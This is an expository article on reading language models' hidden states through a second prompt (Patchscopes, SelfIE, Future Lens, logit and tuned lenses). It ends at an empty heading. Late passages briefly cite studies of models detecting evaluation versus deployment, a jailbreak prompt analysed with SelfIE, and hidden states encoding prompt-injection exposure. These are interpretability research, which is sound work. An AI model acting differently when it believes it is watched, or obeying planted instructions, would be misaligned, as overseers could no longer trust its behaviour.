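# Reading a language model's hidden states through a second prompt

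## Hidden states and earlier ways of reading them

A language model predicts the text that follows its input. To do this, it computes hundreds or thousands of vectors called hidden states, which are long lists of numbers that people can't interpret just by looking at them. Everything the model works out about its input has to pass through these states, so people who study models want to read them. In one family of methods, a researcher copies a hidden state from the model's run on one text, inserts it into a run on a second prompt, such as a request for a description, and lets the model continue writing from there. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general form of this idea, and a method named SelfIE also uses it. The output is ordinary prose, but it is hard to tell whether it describes the hidden state or is just what a fluent model would have written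 anyway.

Using a second prompt is an indirect way to read a vector. Understanding why it might be useful requires knowing what a hidden state is and what the older tools can extract from it.

### One sentence inside a model

Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). For example, the fragment "The Space Needle is in downtown" comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), a study of where the model GPT-2 XL stores facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) shows the tower's name split into four tokens, "The", "Space", "Need" and "le", so the whole fragment has seven.

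The model starts by looking up a vector for each token, the embedding, and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. Then come the layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. Each layer updates the vector at every position, and the vector that stands at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is the hidden state $h_i^\ell$. The update is a sum:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

The term $a_i^\ell$ comes from attention, which gathers information from the states of the tokens so far. The term $m_i^\ell$ comes from a small feed-forward network that works on this position alone. Seven tokens and 48 layers give 336 hidden states, each 1,600 numbers long in this model.

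Since each layer only adds to what it receives, the state at any point is the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream and writes its result back, and what it writes stays unless a later layer deletes it. Each position has its own stream. Only attention moves information between streams, and in models that generate text, position $i$ can draw only on positions 1 to $i$.

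In "Space Needle", the state at "Need" cannot include information from the "le" that follows it, so the name is complete only at "le". The embedding of "le" represents only a word fragment and is the same in every sentence, but attention brings in information from "Space" and "Need", and some layers later the state at that position can represent a particular tower. A hidden state therefore represents a token in its context, and researchers studying how a model represents a name usually look at the name's last token.

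After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the hidden state of the last token, "downtown". It multiplies that state by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The expected next token here is "Seattle". To generate more text, the program running the model appends the chosen token and runs the model again, now on eight tokens, then nine. A model generates all its text this way, including any description of a hidden state.

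"Seattle" does not appear in the fragment. The model supplied it from its weights, the numbers that are set in training and stay the same for every input. Facts supplied this way are usually called parametric knowledge. They make hidden states harder to read than it seems, because a model that gets only a name can still produce facts about the thing named.

### Probes

One way to find out whether the state at "le" already holds the tower's city is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on hidden states. This approach goes back to about 2015. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains probes with the example of sentiment. The researcher runs the model on positive and negative sentences and saves the hidden state $h$ from one chosen layer for each sentence. A linear probe is a vector $u$ and a constant $c$, fitted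 so that $u \cdot h + c$ is above zero for the positive sentences and below zero for the negative ones. If the probe also sorts sentences outside its training set, the states at that layer differ by sentiment along the direction $u$.

A probe can only return labels from the set it was given. To train one for the city question, a researcher would need many landmarks labelled with their cities, and a probe trained only on Paris, Rome and New York would have to place the Space Needle in one of those. Ghandeharioun and colleagues say more generally that probing scales badly to many classes and does not work when the classes are not known beforehand. Probing is also laborious because a large model needs a separate probe for each layer, as Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) point out in *Lenses*, a chapter for a university course.

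A high score is also hard to interpret. The probe is itself trained, so it may learn the task from the labels instead of finding the answer in the state. Ferrando and colleagues describe a check in which the labels are randomised and the probe is retrained. If it still does well, its score reflects its own capacity. Passing this check shows that states and labels are correlated, but not that the model uses the information. Testing that requires intervening in the model. In one such experiment, researchers subtracted a multiple of the sentiment direction from the residual stream, and the model then wrote text of the opposite sentiment. This is much better evidence than the probe's accuracy, but researchers still have to think of the property in advance.

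### Reading a state as a guess at the next token

The model already has a part that turns hidden states into tokens, namely $W_U$. Normally it acts only on the last layer. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies it to the earlier ones as well:

$$p_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, h_i^{\ell})$$

In practice, the model's final normalisation step first rescales the state. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining such tools to non-experts, describes the output as the prediction the model would make if it stopped at this layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) make this precise in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. The model's real output depends on $h_i^\ell$ plus everything the remaining layers add to it, and the logit lens sets those additions to zero.

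This method needs no labelled data or training, and its classes are the whole vocabulary instead of just three cities. It has also led to findings that few people would have thought to train a probe for. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, describes how Wendler and colleagues applied it to multilingual models. They found that the first layers stay close to the input language, the middle layers use a concept space that leans towards English, and the last layers shift to the output language.

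According to the same survey, the method's weak point is its assumption that intermediate states are in the same vector space as the output vocabulary. This is often roughly true because each layer adds to the state it receives, but nothing guarantees it, and in some models it fails badly. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token itself. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 and was also biased, consistently favouring certain tokens compared with the model's real output. They measured this bias at 4 to 5 bits for most layers. The final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a small and a large model of the same family, differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

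Their repair is the tuned lens, which puts a learned affine map (a matrix and an offset) in front of the unembedding:

$$p_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U (A_\ell h_i^{\ell} + b_\ell)\big)$$

Each layer gets its own $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$. Training adjusts them to bring the lens's distribution as close as possible to the one the model produces at its last layer, so no human labels are needed. Unlike the training of ordinary probes, this doesn't reward the lens for learning more than the model's output contains. Belrose and colleagues could train a full set in under an hour on one machine with eight GPUs. The tuned lens was far less biased than the logit lens, and it gave readable predictions from the early layers of GPT-Neo, where the logit lens had failed.

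They also checked whether the lens relies on the same features as the model. In layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they found the directions whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed each one from the model's own states and measured how much the model's output changed. The rankings of directions by their effect on the lens and by their effect on the model agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.89, and every direction that affected the lens also affected the model.

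Early layers remain a problem. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) used the tuned lens and found that the top candidates in early layers come mostly from the ten most frequent tokens, a sensible guess before the model has taken in the context. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried both lenses on four models of 6 to 13 billion parameters, and both did poorly in the first ten layers, though the tuned lens did slightly better. They expected this because the model is still putting the words of its input together in those layers, a process one might want to observe.

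Lenses have another limit, which applies at every layer. A lens at position $i$ estimates what comes after token $i$. In the example, the token after "le" is "is", so training pushes the tuned lens at that position towards words like "is". An accurate lens may therefore show little about Seattle or towers, even if the state contains a lot of information about both. *PatchLens* makes a related point about the logit lens, which is that information the model relies on in later layers may never appear among the top tokens.

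### Activation patching

Unlike lenses and probes, activation patching changes the model's computation. The researcher replaces a state in one run with the corresponding state from another, lets the remaining layers compute as usual, and observes the effect on the output. If the prediction changes from "Italy" to "France", as in an illustration by Ferrando and colleagues, the inserted state carried information that determines which of the two the model predicts.

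Meng and colleagues used a version of this to trace facts through GPT-2 XL. In a clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and they save every hidden state. In a corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which usually stops the model from giving the right answer. For a close variant of the sentence, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* reports that the probability of "Seattle" fell from 0.923 to 0.001. They then repeat the corrupted run but restore one hidden state to its clean value. The resulting increase in the right answer's probability measures how much that state matters.

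Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points, nearly half of the loss. This is more surprising than an effect from a state right before the prediction, because the subject's last token, such as the "le" of "Needle", comes several tokens earlier.

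That vector might hold the city, or it might hold only the identity of the tower, which later layers then use to fetch the city from the weights. The 8.7 points are consistent with both possibilities. Meng and colleagues partly distinguished them by repeating the restorations with the feed-forward networks at that position frozen in their corrupted condition. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. So an early state seems to hold information the model still has to use to look up the fact, while a later state seems to hold the fact itself. This conclusion required a second experiment, and it covers only where the fact comes in, not what else the vector holds.

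Patching has technical problems too. Using noise or a vector of zeros can put a model into states that don't occur in normal use. Ferrando and colleagues warn that later components sometimes compensate for an intervention, which makes it hard to tell what any one part does. The result is also a number about one prediction that the researcher chose beforehand.

Even when these tools work as intended, they show what the state at "le" represents only through a label, a list of single tokens or a change in probability. Ghandeharioun and colleagues object that none of these is an explanation in natural language. A language model already turns hidden states into sentences whenever it generates text, and patching shows that it can continue computing with a state taken from elsewhere. The researchers propose combining these two abilities to have the model "translate" its own hidden states into words.

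## How a hidden state is inserted into a second prompt

Ghandeharioun and colleagues examine what a model represents at the word "CEO" in "Amazon's former CEO attended Oscars" by copying the hidden state at that word into the model's run on a second prompt, "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?". Each item before the question mark is a word or number, an arrow, and the same word or number again. In a blog post on the method, they explain that a model trained to predict the next token should continue this pattern by repeating whatever word stands in place of the question mark. They keep the question mark in the text but replace its hidden state with the one from "CEO", and the model writes "Jeff Bezos".

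Neither text names Bezos, but "Amazon's former CEO" identifies him. The words "attended Oscars" can't have helped, because they come after "CEO" and attention doesn't reach later words. The copied state may already have contained his name, or the model may have added it while processing the second text. Interpreting such an answer requires knowing exactly what the procedure does.

### The procedure step by step

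The source prompt is the text under inspection, and the target prompt is the second text. The placeholder is the token in the target prompt whose hidden state is overwritten, here the question mark. The inspected model produces the hidden state and the reading model writes the answer, though in this example they are the same model.

1. The researcher runs the source prompt through the inspected model and saves the hidden state $h$ at the chosen token and layer (the source layer).
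2. If necessary, a function $f$ transforms $h$, for example to fit it to a different model.
3. The researcher runs the reading model on the target prompt, up to a chosen layer (the target layer). This run is the target pass.
4. At that layer, $f(h)$ replaces the placeholder's hidden state. All other states stay as they are.
5. The remaining layers compute as usual and give a next token. The program appends it and repeats the process until there is an answer.

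The insertion doesn't change the states of tokens before the placeholder. At the placeholder's position, the later layers process the inserted state, and attention adds information from the earlier tokens ("cat", "135" and so on). The target prompt affects the reading through this attention, which carries the pattern of repetition from those tokens' states to the inserted vector.

If the placeholder is the last token of the prompt, the model predicts the first token of the answer from the placeholder's position. Each later token has its own position and can use the inserted state only through attention in the layers above the target layer. In the layers below, attention still uses the placeholder's original states, which can interfere with longer answers.

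Ghandeharioun and colleagues give a fully specified example in their conference slides, unlike the "CEO" example, which has no stated model or layer. They ran "Cape Town is located in the country of" through Vicuna-13B, took the state at position 2 and layer 3, and inserted it at the last position of each of three target prompts at layer 0, the start of the target pass. "Tell me a story about X" produced a story about a girl named Nandi in Cape Town. "Generally, the weather in X" continued with mild winters and warm summers. "The latitude and longitude of X" continued with "South Africa" and the coordinates 28.6 degrees south and 19.2 degrees east.

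Cape Town is at about 34 degrees south, so these coordinates are nearly 600 kilometres off. The three readings fit the same city, but much of their content can't describe the inserted vector. Nandi is made up for the story, and South Africa doesn't appear in the source prompt.

### The formal definition

Four things determine which hidden state is under inspection: the source prompt $S$, the position $i$, the inspected model $\mathcal{M}$ and the source layer $\ell$. Ghandeharioun and colleagues define a way of reading it, which they call a Patchscope, by five more:

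$$(T,\; i^*,\; f,\; \mathcal{M}^*,\; \ell^*)$$

$T$ is the target prompt, $i^*$ the placeholder's position in it, $f$ the transformation, $\mathcal{M}^*$ the reading model and $\ell^*$ the target layer. The insertion itself is one assignment, in which the bar marks a state in the target pass:

$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

The function $f$ maps the inspected model's hidden states, which have length $d$, to vectors of length $d^*$, the length of the reading model's hidden states. In most experiments $f$ is the identity, so the state is inserted unchanged. It can also be a learned linear or affine map, or a more complex function that uses other data.

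Terms differ between papers. In Patchscopes, the "source model" is the inspected model and the "target model" is the reading model. Other papers call the inspected model the "target model", so a claim about what "the target model" can do may be about either one. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024), an interactive article about the method, calls the target prompt an "inspection prompt", while the work on SelfIE calls it an "interpretation prompt". Stars in the notation mark the place of insertion in Patchscopes, but in SelfIE they mark the place the state comes from.

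### Future Lens

Researchers had used this kind of insertion before it had a general definition. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked whether a single hidden state holds information about several upcoming tokens, not just the next one. For example, the model GPT-J-6B continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The state at "in" has to lead to "New", the next token, but it is less obvious that it should also contain anything about "York" or "City".

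The hidden state at the last token of the source text was inserted, at the same layer, at the last token of an unrelated generic prompt such as "Please, tell me something about". Nothing in that prompt suggests New York, so if the model continues it with "New York City" after the insertion, the state must have carried something that led to those words.

To test for a later token, such as the "York" in "New York", Pal and colleagues append the correct first token, "New", in the target pass and compare the model's next prediction with the one in the original run. "York" is a good guess after "New" in almost any text, so they compare their results with a bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before it. This model gets the second token right 20.1% of the time.

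The test set consisted of 1,000 positions in ordinary text where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Pal and colleagues tried four fixed prompts, including "The multi-tokens present here are". With states from layer 14 of 28, these recovered the second token in 21.8% of cases where the last source token was shorter than four characters and in 18.0% of the rest, which is no real improvement on the bigram model.

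They then replaced the wording with a soft prompt, a sequence of ten vectors that take the place of token embeddings and don't correspond to any words. There is one soft prompt $c$ for each layer, trained on 10,000 sampled tokens while GPT-J's own weights stay fixed. If $p_N$ is the original run's distribution for the token $N$ places after the next one, and $\hat{p}_N$ is the distribution after the insertion, training looks for

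$$\min_{c}\; \mathrm{KL}(\hat{p}_N ;\, p_N)$$

where KL is a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Training for the second token ($N=1$) worked best, and the resulting prompts did surprisingly well on later tokens too.

The soft prompt was most accurate at layer 14, where it got 46.9% of the short tokens and 52.1% of the rest right, so information about what comes after the next token seems to be easiest to recover about halfway through the model. Accuracy for the immediate next token was highest at the last layer. The information about later tokens isn't confined to well-known names. For named entities of several tokens, the soft prompt got the second, third and fourth tokens right in 44%, 42% and 37% of cases, about the same as for other text or slightly less. Accuracy depended much more on the model's confidence, rising from 26% where confidence was below 30% to 95% where it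 was above 90%.

Pal and colleagues also trained linear models to predict the later token directly from the hidden state. The soft prompt beat them in seven of eight categories of source token, and the exception, uppercase tokens without a leading space, made up only 2.4% of the test set. But some of the soft prompt's lead may come from the correct first token, which is given to the target pass but not to the linear models.

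Accuracy more than doubled with the soft prompts, even though the hidden states were the same as for the fixed prompts. So when a fixed prompt fails, the information may well still be in the state. Pal and colleagues suggest that it may just be less prominent. The trained soft prompt can't supply the answers to individual cases itself, because the same ten vectors are used for every state from a given layer. But it might still improve the model's guesses in general, and the bigram comparison doesn't rule this out.

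For individual texts, Pal and colleagues show the four tokens that the soft prompt recovers from the hidden state at each position and layer. For "Marty McFly from", states from early layers at "from" lead to places such as Australia, while the state at layer 25 leads to "Back to the Future". The film title suggests that the model has connected the name with the film, but it continues the text rather than describing what the state represents.

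### SelfIE

*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) aims to produce descriptions of hidden states without any training. It relies on a chat model's ability to summarise or repeat a passage in its prompt. The method puts a placeholder where the passage would be and replaces the placeholder's hidden state with the one to be described. The model should then summarise the inserted hidden state as it would a passage. One of the target prompts is a placeholder followed by "Please repeat the previous message".

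Most of the experiments in SelfIE use LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. The user's message in the target prompt is just the placeholder repeated five times, and the model's reply is prefilled with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". At layer 3, SelfIE overwrites all five placeholders with the same hidden state, and it repeats this in every forward pass while the model generates its answer. In the Patchscopes notation, the reading model is the same as the inspected model, $f$ is the identity and $\ell^*$ is 3, although the definition must be extended slightly to allow five positions.

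In the "CEO" example the placeholder comes last, but here it comes before the request. The answer starts at the colon after "message", so attention has to carry all information from the inserted state to that position. This requires enough layers after the insertion, which is one reason to insert the state at an early layer.

The hidden state can come from any layer but is always inserted at layer 3. It isn't obvious that layer 4 can use a vector from, say, layer 40. Chen and colleagues hypothesise that the residual stream gives states from different layers a common format. They don't test this directly and instead rely on whether the readings are accurate.

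Chen and colleagues mainly test accuracy with TextWorld, a platform that generates text-based games. Each passage describes a series of actions that leave an object in one of two conditions. They take the hidden state at the object's last mention, insert it into a second prompt and ask the model to choose between the two conditions. Over 3,400 passages, the model chose correctly about 60% to 80% of the time, and it did better with states from later layers. A linear probe trained on 100 examples did about as well.

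Chen and colleagues conclude that the readings are faithful to the information in the states. But guessing between two options would already be right about 50% of the time, and the target prompt names both options, so the state only has to favor one of them. A free description can go wrong in many more ways. In one example, they read the states of a model processing a prompt designed to get around its safety training. The readings mention urgency because of a row of exclamation marks, and later a user in crisis, and Chen and colleagues take this to explain why the model complies. The explanation might be right, but unlike in TextWorld, there is no correct answer to compare it with. They do also compute how much the inserted state affects the probability of each word in a reading.

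### The logit lens as a limiting case

The target prompt can act on the inserted state only in the layers that remain after the insertion. If the state goes in at the last layer, none remain. With the placeholder at the end of the prompt, the distribution for the next token is then

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, f(h_i^{\ell}))$$

and $T$ no longer appears in it. The other tokens of the target prompt can influence the last position only through attention, and the insertion overwrites everything that attention has brought there. If $f$ is the identity, this is the logit lens. If $f$ is a learned affine map for each layer, it is the tuned lens. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore treat both lenses as Patchscopes for which the choice of target prompt doesn't matter.

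This is true only of the first token. If the model kept writing, the next position would attend to the target prompt's states in the lower layers, so the output would depend on $T$ again. No attention step comes after the last layer, so the inserted state would affect later tokens only through the first one. A lens can therefore give a list of likely tokens but not a description.

Inserting the state at an earlier layer makes longer answers possible, because more of the reading model's computation acts on the state. That extra computation can also add more of the reading model's own information to the answer. The lenses are at the opposite extreme, where the reading model contributes only the unembedding.

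The causal tracing experiments by Meng and colleagues also fit the definition, with a noisy copy of the source prompt as the target prompt. Methods that set a state to zero fit too, with an $f$ that ignores its input. Probes don't fit, because they use a trained classifier instead of a target pass. In all the methods below, the model that reads the hidden state is also the model being inspected.

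| Method | Target prompt | Position of insertion | $f$ | Target layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition prompt | "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?" | Last token | Identity | Same as source layer |
| Future Lens, fixed | A generic phrase | Last token | Identity | Same as source layer |
| Future Lens, learned | Ten trained vectors | Last vector | Identity | Same as source layer |
| SelfIE | Five placeholders and a request to summarise | All five placeholders | Identity | 3 |
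| Causal tracing | Source prompt with noise | Same as source position | Identity | Same as source layer |
| Logit lens | No effect | Last token | Identity | Last |
| Tuned lens | No effect | Last token | Learned affine map | Last |

Ghandeharioun and colleagues list a linear $f$ for Future Lens, but Pal and colleagues copy the state unchanged when they use prompts. They use linear maps only in the separate models that they compare with the prompts.

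### What a successful reading guarantees

After the insertion, the hidden state is cut off from its source prompt. The target pass gets the target prompt and the vector $f(h)$, and no further information from the source text can enter. If $T$ and $f$ are the same for every source text, this gives a simple bound:

$$I(S;\, \text{answer}) \le I(S;\, h)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much information one variable contains about another. The answer can't contain more information about the source prompt than the hidden state does. This limit wouldn't hold if the run continued on the source prompt, because later layers could keep adding information from the prompt's other tokens.

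The bound assumes the researcher doesn't put information about the source text into the target prompt. Future Lens does put such information there when it appends "New" before testing for "York", so its results mean little without the bigram comparison. A function $f$ that draws on other data could cause the same problem.

Even when the assumption holds, the bound applies only to the source prompt and doesn't limit what the reading model adds from its weights. For example, the target pass could produce "Jeff Bezos" in two ways. The inspected model may have already retrieved his name by the source layer, so the target pass only has to repeat it. Or the state may represent something like "former head of Amazon", and the later layers of the target pass retrieve the name. The Space Needle tracing experiments had the same ambiguity.

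Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the insertion "can augment the representation with additional information", so a successful reading doesn't guarantee that the state stores everything in the answer. They claim that the information can be decoded from the state using this computation. This is more modest than their description of a model "translating" its hidden states, since a translation isn't supposed to add facts.

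The difference matters most when the target prompt asks for a fact. In one experiment by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, the target prompt is "The largest city in x", and the inserted state comes from the word "States" in a text that mentions the United States. An answer containing "New York City" counts as correct. They kept only examples where the model also answers correctly when the prompt names the country in plain text. In every example, then, the model's weights can supply the city once the model has the country, so the state only needs to identify the country. Ghandeharioun and colleagues say that success here means the state holds enough for the model to work out the attribute, in this case the city, without the original context. It doesn't mean that the state explicitly encodes the attribute.

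Readings are easier to interpret when the answer comes from the source text. In another example, Ghandeharioun and colleagues use the source prompt "Patchscopes is robust. It helps interpret…" and take the state at "It" after four layers. They read it with the same repetition prompt as in the "CEO" example, and the model writes "Patchscopes". The target prompt doesn't contain this word, and a model is unlikely to produce a newly coined name from its weights. The name must have reached the state at "It" within the first four layers, through attention to the start of the text.

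## How the target prompt changes what is recovered

A target prompt can ask for a single word, one attribute or a full description, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a different prompt for each of these tasks. The reading therefore depends on the target prompt. If the prompt names two possible answers, weak information in the state is enough to favour one of them, whereas a prompt that asks for a summary leaves even the topic open.

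The table shows five common prompt formats applied to one hidden state, taken from a middle layer at the token "le" in "The Space Needle is in downtown". The outputs are illustrative, and no model produced them.

| Format | Target prompt | What the state has to supply | Illustrative output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?" | A word or a name | "Space Needle" |
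| Unfinished relation | "The city that is home to x" | Enough to identify the tower | "is Seattle" |
| Names and descriptions | Three names with descriptions, then "x" | Enough to identify the tower | ": Observation tower in Seattle" |
| Forced choice | "x", then "Choosing between Seattle and Portland, I think the city is:" | Anything that favours one of the two cities | "Seattle" |
| Open request | "x", then "Sure, I'll summarize your message:" | The topic and whatever there is to say about it | "The message is about a famous landmark in Seattle" |

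Four of these outputs contain "Seattle", but the word is different evidence about the hidden state in each. The reading model would get the forced choice right even if the state represented only the north-western United States, as long as it made Oregon slightly less likely. The relation prompt needs a state that identifies the tower, but the reading model can recall the city from its own knowledge. The description and summary prompts don't mention a city, which makes the name look like stronger evidence, though the reading model may have added it because descriptions of towers usually say where they are.

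### Repeating a token

The repetition prompt is the simplest format to score because the answer is a single token. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested it on LLaMA2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 12B, with 2,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. They cut each passage at a random point and took the state at the last remaining token. A reading counted as correct if its most likely token matched the one the model originally predicted after the shortened passage. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", the correct reading would be "Seattle", not "downtown".

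A repetition prompt probably brings out whichever word is most prominent in the state at a given layer. In early layers the state mostly represents the token at its own position, and in later layers it moves towards the token that should come next. This would explain why a repetition prompt can recover the next token instead of the current one.

From layer 10 upwards, the repetition prompt beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens in all four models, with gains of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. However, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a simplified tuned lens, which they fitted by linear regression from each layer's states to the final states, using 10,000 passages. Belrose and colleagues trained theirs to match the model's output distribution, and it's unclear whether the repetition prompt would also beat that version.

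Part of the advantage might come from the layers after the insertion, which process the state further and which both lenses skip, rather than from the examples in the prompt. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested this on LLaMA2 with a target prompt made of padding tokens and one ordinary token, placed at the same position as the inspected token in its source text. The later layers still process the state, but the prompt has no pattern to continue. This prompt performed worse overall than the repetition prompts, so the examples do contribute something.

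The choice of examples in the prompt seems to matter much less. Five sets of randomly chosen tokens, of different lengths, gave similar results on LLaMA2, especially in the upper layers. This makes sense if the examples only establish that the second item copies the first. Formats that rely on the meaning of their words are less stable.

### Completing a relation

With an unfinished phrase such as "The largest city in x" as the target prompt, the same procedure can be used to recover one attribute. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested this format with GPT-J on 12 kinds of relation and 1,453 datapoints. For each subject, they sampled five passages that mention it from a collection of Wikipedia articles, cut each passage to at most 20 tokens and took the state at the subject's last token. They counted a reading as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in the first 20 generated tokens.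 They compared this method with a linear probe trained for each layer, and averaged the results of both over all source layers.

| Relation | Probe (%) | Target prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside colour of a fruit | 35.5 | 71.0 |
| Phase of a substance | 73.8 | 91.9 |
| Task done with a tool | 10.1 | 48.1 |
| CEO of a company | 5.0 | 47.8 |
| Currency of a country | 17.7 | 51.0 |
| Country a food comes from | 5.1 | 63.8 |
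| Inside colour of a fruit | 37.4 | 38.0 |
| Athlete's position | 75.9 | 72.2 |
| Athlete's sport | 53.8 | 46.3 |
| Company behind a product | 58.9 | 63.2 |
| Constellation of a star | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| Category of an object | 65.6 | 54.8 |

The target prompt was significantly better on the first six relations and significantly worse on the last, where the answer is a broader category for an object. The differences on the other five were not significant.

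Some of the widest gaps probably reflect the probe's limitations more than what the hidden states contain. The probe's fixed set of answers is a serious handicap when almost every company has its own CEO. The probe also had little training data, since six of the 12 relations had fewer than 40 datapoints. Where there are few possible answers, as with an athlete's sport or position, the probe did as well as the target prompt. Ghandeharioun and colleagues left seven further relations out of the main comparison because they had too few examples to train a probe. On one of these, "largest city", the target prompt got 67.8% right and the probe got none right.

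The scoring also favours the target prompt, because it counted an answer as correct if any target layer produced it. Still, a researcher can ask about a new attribute by writing half a sentence, and for many attributes this works at least as well as collecting labels and training a classifier. As in the New York City example, though, the attribute itself may come from the model's weights.

### Describing an entity

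A relation prompt assumes that the researcher knows what kind of thing the state represents. For example, a prompt asking for the largest city makes sense for a country but not for an actor. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a target prompt of names and short descriptions to find out how a model interprets a name. The prompt begins "Syria: Country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", continues with a similar entry for Samsung and ends with "x". The reading model should then treat the inserted state as the next name and describe it.

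In the main example, the source prompt is "Diana, Princess of Wales" and the hidden state comes from its last token, "Wales", in Vicuna 13B. With the state from layer 1 or 2, the model writes "Country in the United Kingdom", and with the state from layer 3, "Country in Europe". After layer 4 it describes a title held by queens, and after layer 5 a title for the wife of the Prince of Wales. It first describes Diana herself after layer 6, giving her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles.

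The sequence suggests that attention brings in the name piece by piece, starting with the nearest words. "Princess" must have reached the state by layer 4, because the target prompt contains nothing about royalty and the source text is no longer available after the insertion. The last step is less certain, because Diana is the best-known Princess of Wales and a reading model could produce her name from the title alone. It didn't do so with the state from layer 5, so something about "Diana" probably arrived in layer 6, but the reading can't show how much.

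Other names follow the same pattern, with stranger intermediate readings. For "Alexander the Great", Pythia 12B first describes Great Britain, then the Wall Street Crash of 1929 and the Great Depression, and at layer 5 the Greek ruler. "Will Smith" is first read as the Smithsonian museum in Vicuna and as the gun maker Smith & Wesson in Pythia. For "Paris Hilton", Vicuna's first reading is "y: a type of pasta", because the last token is just "ton". Ghandeharioun and colleagues take this to mean rigatoni.

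The target prompt calls for a name followed by a description, so the reading model completes any fragment it receives to form a name. In the source text "ton" is the end of "Hilton", but the reading model makes it part of another word, which is why an early reading describes pasta. The early readings are good evidence that the state doesn't yet represent the whole name, but they don't show that Vicuna briefly represents Paris Hilton as pasta. What they describe depends largely on the format and on which names are common in the reading model's training data.

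To measure the trend beyond single examples, Ghandeharioun and colleagues generated descriptions of the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities in PopQA, a set of factual questions, from their hidden states. They compared these descriptions with Wikipedia's using ROUGE-L, which scores how many words two texts share in the same order. In the Vicuna models, the similarity rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell, partly because of where the hidden states were inserted. The least popular entities scored much lower throughout. Their low scores could mean that the inspected model never forms a clear representation of the entity, or that the reading model lacks the information to describe it. The test used the same model for both roles, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

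### Choosing between given answers

The conditions of objects in a story are harder to read than names, because they depend on what happens in the text. In one TextWorld passage that Chen and colleagues used, the player is in a bedroom with an antique trunk and a closed wooden door, and opens the trunk. The words "open" and "closed" both occur in the passage, so a hidden state that only recorded recent words would be of little help in reading the door's condition.

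The target prompt for SelfIE names the object and lists the two possible conditions in random order. It begins the model's reply with a promise to choose strictly between them, and ends with "I think the current state of [entity] is:". Chen and colleagues also removed cues from the data so that a probe with access to only the object or only the passage couldn't do better than chance. These precautions make the 60% to 80% accuracy stronger evidence that the hidden state contains some information about the object's condition.

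They describe this result as recovering 60% to 80% of the information about that condition, which overstates it. If the two conditions are equally common and the errors go both ways equally often, an accuracy of $p$ corresponds to

$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per answer, out of one bit for a perfect reader. At 80% accuracy this is 0.28 bits, and at 60% it is 0.03. The state may hold more than the reading gets out of it. But a forced choice can be well above chance and still recover only a small part of what there is to know.

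The format also requires a reading model that follows instructions. The 70B version of LLaMA-2-Chat gave an answer other than the two options in 3.84% of cases, the 13B version in 17.68% and the 7B version in 27.17%. The smaller models had lower accuracy overall, but when Chen and colleagues counted only the replies that picked one of the options, all three sizes did about equally well. The smaller models' lower accuracy therefore came mainly from failures to follow instructions, not from less informative states. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) addresses this by hand-crafting the prompts for untrained readers until almost every reply has the right format.

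Even a model that follows instructions may prefer the option it read last. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a precaution against this. The researchers ask a model trained to answer questions about hidden states whether the inspected model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. They ask with the two options in both orders and average the results. For each order, they compare the scores of the two answer words directly, so they don't have to interpret a written reply.

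The approach extends to longer lists. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) describes a probe that could predict from hidden states whether a model had been exposed to instructions planted in outside material. The researchers didn't know what the probe was picking up, and they judged a single description too narrow to capture several features, so they wrote a list of possible explanations and scored each one. The resulting profile covers more than a single description could, but it has the old limitation of probes, since it can't include an explanation that nobody put on the list.

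### Asking for a summary or a meaning

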